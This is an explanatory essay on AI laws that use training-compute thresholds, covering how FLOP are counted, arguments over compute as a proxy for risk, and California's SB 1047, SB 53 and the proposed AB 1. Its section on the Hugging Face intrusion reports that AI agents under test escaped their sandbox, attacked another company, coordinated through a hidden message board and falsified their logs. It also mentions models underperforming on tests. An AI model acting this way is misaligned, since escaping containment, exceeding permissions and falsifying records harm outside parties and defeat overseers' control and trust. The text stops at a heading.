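# AI rules tied to technical measures that go out of date, such as training-compute thresholds

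## Why AI laws use measurable stand-ins for danger, and how these go out of date

A government can write strict rules for artificial intelligence and fund their enforcement well, but still regulate the wrong models if it poorly defines whom the rules cover. Legislators want to reach the AI models that could do great harm, for instance by helping someone attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that danger directly, and certainly not before the model exists, so legislators attach legal duties to a proxy, a stand-in that engineers can measure. The condition that brings a developer, a model or an activity under a rule is the rule's trigger.

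For AI models, the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The amount that triggers a rule is called a compute threshold. California's threshold is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union's is 10^25. These thresholds are fixed in law, while engineers keep changing what a given number of operations can produce.

### Counting the operations

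A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it processes text in tokens, fragments about as long as a short word. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance to the car's speed. An Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

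Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of its training text can estimate the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) explains the 6 as the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running the text through the model to predict each next token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

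Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is what about 33,000 A100 chips could do in a week at their full rated speed. This is below 10^25 and about one-sixteenth of 10^26, so neither threshold would bring the model under a rule. The developer would have to train the same model on nearly 24 trillion tokens to pass 10^25, and on about 238 trillion to pass 10^26.

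The formula is rough, but the error rarely matters. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models, which is 12 to 20 per cent higher than the formula's result. Adding 20 per cent to the example would bring it to about 7.6 × 10^24, still under both thresholds.

Deciding what to count as training compute causes more trouble than the arithmetic. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts only those active parameters. Post-training, which follows the first pass over text (pretraining), needs a separate estimate. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and the training process reinforces the good ones. Under the same paper's method, each generated token takes two forward passes and a full training step, or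 roughly ten operations per parameter. Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the legal count because in 2024 fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to a model's pretraining compute, but a recital in the EU's law includes it. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard, so two honest developers could report different totals for the same work.

### From operations to danger

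Heim and Koessler break the reasoning behind compute thresholds into three steps. More training compute goes with lower loss, lower loss goes with greater capability, and greater capability goes with greater risk. Each step is a correlation that loses some information.

Loss, or pretraining loss, is a model's average error in predicting text after the first stage of training. It falls as training compute grows, along fairly regular curves that researchers call scaling laws, provided the developer keeps the model's design and training method the same. These curves therefore leave out gains from better data, designs and training methods. They also flatten as compute grows. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use a mathematical model to argue that the returns to extra compute will shrink so far that developers with small budgets will come close to matching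 the best models. If they are right, two models on opposite sides of a compute threshold may differ little in what they can do.

The relationship between loss and capability is less regular. Heim and Koessler note that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss improves, and that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on certain tasks. Pretraining loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In that later stage of training, Anthropic's models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

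Some evidence supports using compute as a stand-in. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares the accuracy of many raw pretrained models with the high level of performance that developers have reached after post-training from a given amount of compute. Raw models trained on more compute often scored below others trained on less, but the level attainable after post-training rose steadily with compute. The attainable level is arguably the better measure for a safety rule because it shows what someone could get out of a model. However, the paper finds this clear rise along only one underlying dimension of ability.

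A model's capability is an imperfect measure of its risk, mostly for reasons outside computing. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether the technology helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Safety training matters as well. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives the example of two models with equal training compute, which a threshold treats alike even though only one has had safety training.

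The correlation weakens with each of the three links. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure, but high by the standards of social science) and the errors were independent, training compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) concludes that regulators should never use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

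### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, and Pistillo and colleagues, still defend compute thresholds, largely for practical reasons. Training compute is a single number that does not depend on the make of chip. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can work out the compute before training starts, and a law can require precautions such as protection against theft during training. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards, at least in principle, because cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

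Training-compute thresholds also exempt small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. These figures exclude staff and earlier experiments. University groups and most start-ups do not spend that much on one model.

Training compute has the advantage that it can be checked, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the three yet has an independent technical means of verifying them.

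Regulators could instead test what a model can do and base rules on the results. Tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, but they can't be run until the model exists. Small changes in a test's wording can change its results, developers can make a model underperform, and no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores also depend on how much computation the tester lets the model use while it answers. If the score is still rising when the tester stops, the test understates what the model can do.

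The defenders conclude from this comparison that compute should serve only as a first filter. A crude measure should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and running tests, and the test results should then decide which more demanding safeguards the developer needs. Heim and Koessler find the same design elsewhere, for example in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose.

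### Hooker's objection

Hooker, a computer scientist, thinks the measure is too unstable even for this. Hooker writes that no government that adopted a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 has explained why it chose that number. Researchers could hardly supply the explanation, because they have a poor record of predicting which abilities emerge at which scale. Small models also keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from about 39 to 77 per cent. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

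These comparisons are weaker than they look because they compare parameter counts, and the formula shows that a small model can use a great deal of training compute if it is trained on enough text. Hooker's point about work done after pretraining is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. At the top of that range, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example would perform like one trained with 1.26 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds, but its official count would hardly change. Heim and Koessler reply that every developer can use the same techniques, so the ranking of models should stay much the same, and that regulators could set the threshold ten times lower as a buffer.

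They also object that Hooker misdescribes what existing laws do with thresholds. Both sides agree, however, that compute is an imperfect proxy and want other measures used alongside it. The main question is what happens to a developer who crosses the threshold. An error can do serious harm if the law bans or delays a model, but it does little if the law only requires registration. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes the downside in that case as some companies doing more paperwork than regulators had intended.

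That defence holds for harmless models above the threshold, because the tests that follow will clear them, but it fails for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach those tests.

### Misses and false catches

A miss is a dangerous case that the trigger leaves out, and a false catch is a harmless case that it includes. Legal philosophers call rules with misses under-inclusive and rules with false catches over-inclusive, and they do not regard either as proof of bad drafting. A rule that people can follow will make some errors. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by Winter and Bullock, takes an example from the philosopher Frederick Schauer. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an order to drive safely.

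The errors of a fixed speed limit stay roughly constant, but a fixed compute threshold tends over time to cover more models that it needn't and miss more that it should cover. Chips get cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Developers also learn to get more from the same compute, so capable models appear below the threshold. Winter and Bullock cite an image-recognition task for which the cost of training a model to 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

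Raising the threshold exempts more harmless models but also misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Heim and Koessler therefore give reasons for adjusting it in either direction and do not settle on one. Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a moving one that selects the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models on an index of several measures. This would keep the regulator's workload predictable, but the regulator would examine about the same share of models each year, however many of them were dangerous.

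### Four ways a trigger ages

Triggers go wrong over time for different reasons, and the reason determines the repair.

**The link between compute and capability changes.** Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, keeps improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the gain at four to five times a year, with ranges that run from no gain to tenfold. The estimate rests on the untested assumption that the rate is the same for small and large models. At fourfold a year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes 6.25 × 10^24 two years later, almost exactly as in the worked example above, and a threshold would be ten times too high after about 20 months. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually. If this estimate is roughly right, legislators have much less time than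 they expected. They add that a threshold need not always fall as fast as efficiency rises, because society may get better at handling models of a given strength.

**Models can gain capability from computation that the rule does not count.** A user can make a trained model perform better by letting it work longer on each problem, which takes more inference compute (the computation spent running a trained model). Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that a model below a training threshold might match models above it in this way. Adding inference to the count would not be simple, because the total would then depend on what each user does with the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustration in which repeated attempts and longer reasoning cut the training compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, and finds no existing threshold regime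 that attaches a duty to inference. However, Ord doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, could make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute.

**Developers design products to fall under the threshold.** The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade the superpowers to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. According to Winter and Bullock, the Soviet Union then built missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which the treaty did not cover. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, had a similar loophole. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and Hooker observed that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data under half of the total. Under what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.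 *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that regulators need ways to notice when their measures are losing accuracy, and should not simply replace each one after it fails. Training compute is harder to game than a test score, because a developer who cuts it normally ends up with a less capable model.

**Products can stop fitting the category a law regulates.** In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home recording that required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties. Congress expected digital tape to become the dominant format, and the law's definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. MP3 players copied music from hard drives, and a federal appeals court held that the law did not apply to them. The law was obsolete less than six years after it passed. Compute thresholds are likewise written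 for single models. Hooker notes that many products now combine several models with software tools, and that no rule specifies which components' operations to add up.

When the link between a threshold and capability shifts, a regulator with the power to change the number can fix the threshold. That power would not have helped with the MP3 player, because the law involved had no number to adjust and only Congress could rewrite the definition.

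### Strength and aim

Forecasts of AI regulation often treat a regime's strength and its aim as one property, though each can change without the other. Strength covers the regime's legal powers, budget and penalties, and how ready officials are to use them. Aim is how well the trigger matches the danger, which depends on how many dangerous cases it covers and how many harmless ones it also includes.

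Suppose a regulator secures compliance from 95 per cent of the developers it covers, but its trigger captures only 30 per cent of dangerous models. If compliance is the same for dangerous and harmless models, the rules reach 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29 per cent of dangerous models. Perfect enforcement would raise that to 30 per cent. A better trigger that captured 60 per cent would raise it to about 57 per cent with no extra money or staff. A forecaster who gave this regime a single grade for strictness would rate it highly and expect far too much protection from it. The United States came close to this situation when it kept a limit on computer exports in force until 2006, nearly seven years after, by Winter and Bullock's account, the speed measure behind it had lost any significant relation to its purpose.

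The two ratings also change on different schedules. Strength changes with elections, budgets and court rulings, which leave a public record. Aim can collapse within a year, without any action by a legislature, if a laboratory finds a better way to train models. Aim is also much harder for outsiders to observe because developers usually keep their training totals secret. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

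## California's 10^26 threshold and the Hugging Face intrusion

California took its threshold of 10^26 operations from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that threshold, how they protected the finished models against theft, and the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computation at the time. The number was a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce issued a definition and began updating it regularly. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept 10^26, but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

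### The vetoed bill

By then California's legislature had used the number in Senate Bill 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that passed in August 2024. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would have been the country's first AI safety law. Developers would have had to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, pay for yearly outside audits, and keep the ability to shut a model down.

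SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost requirement was stricter. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and at that price $100 million would have bought roughly 1.4 × 10^26.

From January 2027, the bill would have let California's Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold by regulation, without a new vote of the legislature. If the agency did nothing, the original definition would have stayed in place, according to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. But the agency had no power over the $100 million cost test, which would only have risen with inflation. It could therefore have exempted more models by raising the compute threshold, but could hardly have covered more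 by lowering it. If it had lowered the threshold to 10^25, for example, a training run of that size would still have been exempt because it cost only about $7 million. Falling chip prices would have made this problem worse, because $100 million would have bought more operations each year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after eight Californian members of Congress wrote to him that its concerns were "hypothetical". In his veto message, he criticised the bill's trigger, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Newsom then convened a group of researchers to propose something better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they produced, advised legislators to plan for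 thresholds to change and to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number.

### What SB 53 covers

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It kept the 10^26 figure and dropped the training-cost test. A committee of the California State Assembly described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and very light-touch, since it relies mainly on disclosure. An error in the trigger does less harm when the main duty is to publish documents, which may explain why Newsom accepted the same number a year after calling the earlier trigger misleading.

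The law rests on three definitions, which the California Department of Technology reproduces:

- A **frontier model** is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can be adapted to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.
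- A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power on it to pass the same line.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Under the first definition, post-training counts toward California's threshold. The second applies from the start of a training run, so a developer can come under the law before the model exists. The second definition also protects companies that modify other people's models. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another adds 10^25 more. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. On a literal reading, neither has any obligations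 to the state for that model.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Only large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. The revenue test exempts small firms from these heavier duties, but revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. A well-funded company with a very powerful model and no product to sell would also be exempt. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

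New York has since adopted the same threshold of 10^26 operations in its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. If California corrects its definitions, New York and Illinois will still have to correct theirs separately.

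### The intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. According to the company's account, as reported by KQED, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined them to an isolated environment. The models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own testing. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic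 and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated the attack. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 copies of the models, running as agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software), had found a hidden message board where they left notes for one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some had falsified parts of their activity logs. The investigators had agreed to cover only 18 days and to exclude OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the full extent may be larger.

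SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public knew about it only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had chosen to disclose it. A spokesperson for the office defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of SB 53 but a weak defence in this case, because the intrusion was the kind of event Wiener had anticipated in his bills, in which a company loses control of its own models and they harm someone outside it.

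### Which condition failed

A developer owes the state a report only if two conditions are met. The model must be a frontier model, which depends on the compute threshold, and the event must be a critical safety incident, which has a definition of its own. The enacted law, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's parameters without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
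- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion closely fits the third kind except for the harm it requires. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests losses anywhere near $1 billion.

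Whether the episode fits the fourth kind is less clear. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to this kind of incident, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the type of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Agents that falsify their logs are arguably deceiving their developer to defeat its monitoring, and if so the exclusion would not apply. The state could still answer that the episode did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Snow gave the state's view before METR and Redwood published the strongest evidence of deception later in August. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), an outline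 of the bill meant to repair SB 53, still calls it "unclear" whether the attack met the reporting threshold.

It is harder to establish whether the models had crossed 10^26 operations. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. Mission Local took her to mean the threshold for reporting incidents. It makes at least as much sense to think she meant the compute threshold, since a company can reach that before any incident occurs. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26, which makes the compute reading more plausible but does not establish whether OpenAI's models did.

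The state's own review also points to the incident definition. In September Newsom ordered a study of how to strengthen the law. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited, as part of its background, AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. The Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have put in charge of the compute figure, wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Its main recommendations appear in the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They do not include a new compute figure, but they do include wider incident reporting, state-written safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors.

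On the state's reading, the incident definition therefore didn't cover the intrusion, regardless of the models' training compute. The compute threshold may have excluded it too. The table shows when OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion if the state read the present definition correctly.

| Change to SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations | Models between 10^25 and 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No report | No report |
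| Lower the compute threshold to 10^25 | No report | No report |
| Widen the definition of an incident | Report | No report |
| Make both changes | Report | Report |

Lowering the compute threshold would have achieved nothing without also widening the definition of an incident. Public debate about AI laws focuses on the compute figure, perhaps because it is easy to compare across countries. But a law can set several conditions that must all be met before an incident has to be reported, and the narrowest one limits what the state learns about.

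Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible because the bill would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident in which a covered model acted on its own without a user's request and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. But SB 1047 defined covered models more narrowly than SB 53 because it included a $100 million cost test. Wiener is right only if at least one of OpenAI's models cost enough to train to meet that test.

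### Who can change the definitions

The 2023 order let a cabinet secretary change the compute figure, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency do so. A draft of SB 53 that the California State Assembly's privacy committee analysed in July 2025 similarly let the state attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The legislature had removed that power by September. Under the law as signed, only the legislature can change the definitions, with advice from the Department of Technology.

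The department must assess the evidence and send the legislature recommendations on whether and how to update the definitions. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, with another every year after that. The clause, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* prints in full, requires the department to weigh five things:

1. similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, with a duty to align with any federal definition as far as this is consistent with the law's purposes;
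2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
3. whether developers can tell before they begin to train or deploy a model that the law will cover them;
4. how simple it is to determine whether the law covers a person or a model;
5. whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The third and fourth criteria favour training compute over most alternatives. A definition based on test results would do badly on the third, since nobody can test a model before training it. Compute fits the fifth less well as long as outsiders have to take the developer's word for the total. Together, the criteria make it more likely that the department will propose a different compute threshold than a different measure. They favour clear, predictable definitions. None of them covers how many dangerous models a definition misses, although the clause does set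 a general aim that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development.

That aim does not cover every dangerous model. A model a year behind the best may still be able to do serious harm, particularly if anyone can download it. The legislature acknowledged in one of SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

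The revision clause has a more immediate gap. It covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, so the yearly review omits the part of the law that most clearly failed in July. The timing was also unlucky, because the Department of Technology said it would review only public comments on the three definitions that arrived before June 1, 2026, about six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

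SB 53's defenders see it as a first step that will supply the facts for better laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad policy if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks, and the choice of which companies to cover is among the early design decisions that will shape how California manages those risks for years. The approach is sensible, but it depends on the law's triggers, because the state receives mandatory reports only from the developers and about the incidents that the law already covers. If either definition is too narrow, nobody has to submit the evidence that would reveal the problem. In 2026 California learned about the gap from companies' voluntary disclosures, outside researchers and journalists.

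### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

In August 2026, OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* links the request to the law not having been triggered by the Hugging Face intrusion or by similar cases at Anthropic and Meta. Less than a month after OpenAI's disclosure, the company paused some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, under its own safety rules, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI had judged that Astra had reached a critical level in those rules, at which the model might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The rule was tied directly to an ability, but it was voluntary, and OpenAI decided when it applied.

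Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. Prosecutors can investigate a computer intrusion without relying on SB 53's definitions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing would probably have broken the federal law against computer fraud. Such general laws apply based on what happened and have no compute threshold that could become outdated. However, they apply only after the harm and do not require a company to disclose that its models escaped its control.

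On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend the two parts of SB 53 that may have failed. It would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's loss-of-control cases, and shorten the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour where lives are in imminent danger. It would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who endorses the bill, adds that it carries out the recommendations of the state's November report and goes beyond them in places. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and the state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest companies. The attorney general is a co-sponsor. SB 27, a separate bill introduced the same day, would limit the computing power that companies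 may devote to AI research.

Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. Few of its own recent models reach 10^26, which gives the company reason to think that threshold too high. A threshold of 10^25 would also match the European Union's. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the lower threshold would burden small developers.

Sacks has a point about the cost of reaching the threshold. Many start-ups can afford a training run of 10^25 operations, and the price keeps falling. The projections in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* imply that the change would roughly double the number of models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Some of the extra models will come from companies with few lawyers and no safety team, and many will be harmless.

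AB 1 keeps two levels of duty. According to Bauer-Kahan's outline, the strongest requirements, including the embedded evaluators, would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development for frontier AI. This test would replace the $500 million revenue test. A start-up that spent $7 million on one training run would be far below the new threshold and would mainly face the rules on incidents, risk assessments and disclosure that apply to all frontier developers. These lighter rules would still take up a small team's time, because someone has to watch for incidents at weekends to report them within 24 hours, and the team has to complete an assessment before internal use.

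The spending test also partly addresses the opposite complaint, that a revenue test exempts rich laboratories with nothing to sell. Once it crossed the compute threshold, a company that had raised $2 billion from investors, had no revenue and spent $500 million a year on frontier research would face SB 53's lighter duties and AB 1's heavier ones. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the extra duties on small firms outweigh the value of hearing about dangerous models between 10^25 and 10^26. Sacks's objection succeeds only if they do. If most of the leading companies' models now fall in this range, that value is larger than it looked in 2023, when no company had reached 10^26.

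Some critics say instead that such laws favour the big laboratories, which can afford to comply. Mowshowitz expects this objection to AB 1 and replies that its meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier companies, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. His reply is strong for the evaluators and the other heavy duties, but weaker for the compute threshold, because lowering the threshold brings in smaller competitors.

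### Was the repair quick?

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 a little over 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, about 11 months after the law took effect and less than five months after the intrusion became public. That is fast for a legislature, and it counts against the strongest form of the worry about ossification, in which a rule becomes too costly or slow to revise. California's legislators noticed a defect, the governor's administration studied it, and a powerful committee chair proposed a repair with the attorney general's support. Newsom's office had told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and the political response so far has been consistent with that.

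But AB 1 has not yet passed. According to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the new session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, and the bill will need the signature of Newsom's successor. California's legislature normally finishes in September, and most new laws take effect the following January 1. On that calendar, AB 1 would apply from January 2028, about 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately.

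If algorithmic efficiency improves fourfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 4.4 × 10^24 when AB 1 took effect 27 months later, which is below even the new threshold of 10^25. Any rate of improvement above about 2.8 times a year would also put it below that threshold. The true rate could be lower, and 10^25 would still cover many more models than 10^26. Even so, a tenfold cut made through ordinary legislation may do little more than offset the efficiency gains made before it takes effect.

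The other reason for caution is that the repair followed a very public failure. Hundreds of AI agents had attacked a well-known company, the story was in the news for weeks, and officials had to explain in public why the law did not apply. A compute threshold seldom fails so visibly. A dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold, so its training triggers nothing under the law and leads to no hearing. AB 1's new compute figure reached the legislature together with a repair to the incident definition, which had failed publicly. Without the intrusion, the new figure would have depended on the Department of Technology's yearly report, which is the only part of SB 53 designed to catch a threshold that goes out of date unnoticed, and which the legislature is free to ignore.

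## Claude models trained below 10^26 operations

On December 4, 2026, three days before Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed roughly how much computation the company uses to train its models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively, IT之家 reports. Kaplan published the company's pretraining loss curve the same day.

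McCandlish argued that training compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than outsiders had assumed, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. AI systems now do part of the research on those algorithms, so he thinks progress could speed up even if training runs stay the same size. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs. He also blamed the 10^26 threshold for the law's failure to cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but under the state's interpretation, the incident definition excluded the intrusion regardless of the threshold.

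### What the disclosure leaves out

Anthropic gave no training-compute total for any particular model, and the "most" in its statement allows for exceptions, which could be the most important models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, makes this point in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He thinks the statement could be true even if Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable model lines, were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The models below the threshold would then probably be several versions of Opus, a smaller line. In that case, California's threshold would still cover Anthropic's strongest models but not the slightly less capable ones.

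The accounting method is also unclear. According to backslashN, McCandlish later said that the figure includes post-training, which makes it easier to compare with California's legal count. But companies often build a new model by training an old one further. Suppose Anthropic trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later added 4 × 10^25 to make its successor. California would count 1.2 × 10^26 for the successor, which is above the threshold, but Anthropic would report only 4 × 10^25 if it counted just the new training. Nesov suspects from the published loss curves that both Anthropic and OpenAI continue to train existing models.

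Other developers have not made a similar disclosure, and McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see their figures. He believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a 10^25 threshold would affect it more than most. This comparison deserves less trust than the statement about Anthropic's own models, because a company has commercial reasons to call itself efficient. The statement about its own models is at least awkward for Anthropic, since it shows that many of them fall outside a law the company supported.

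### Why outsiders expected 10^27

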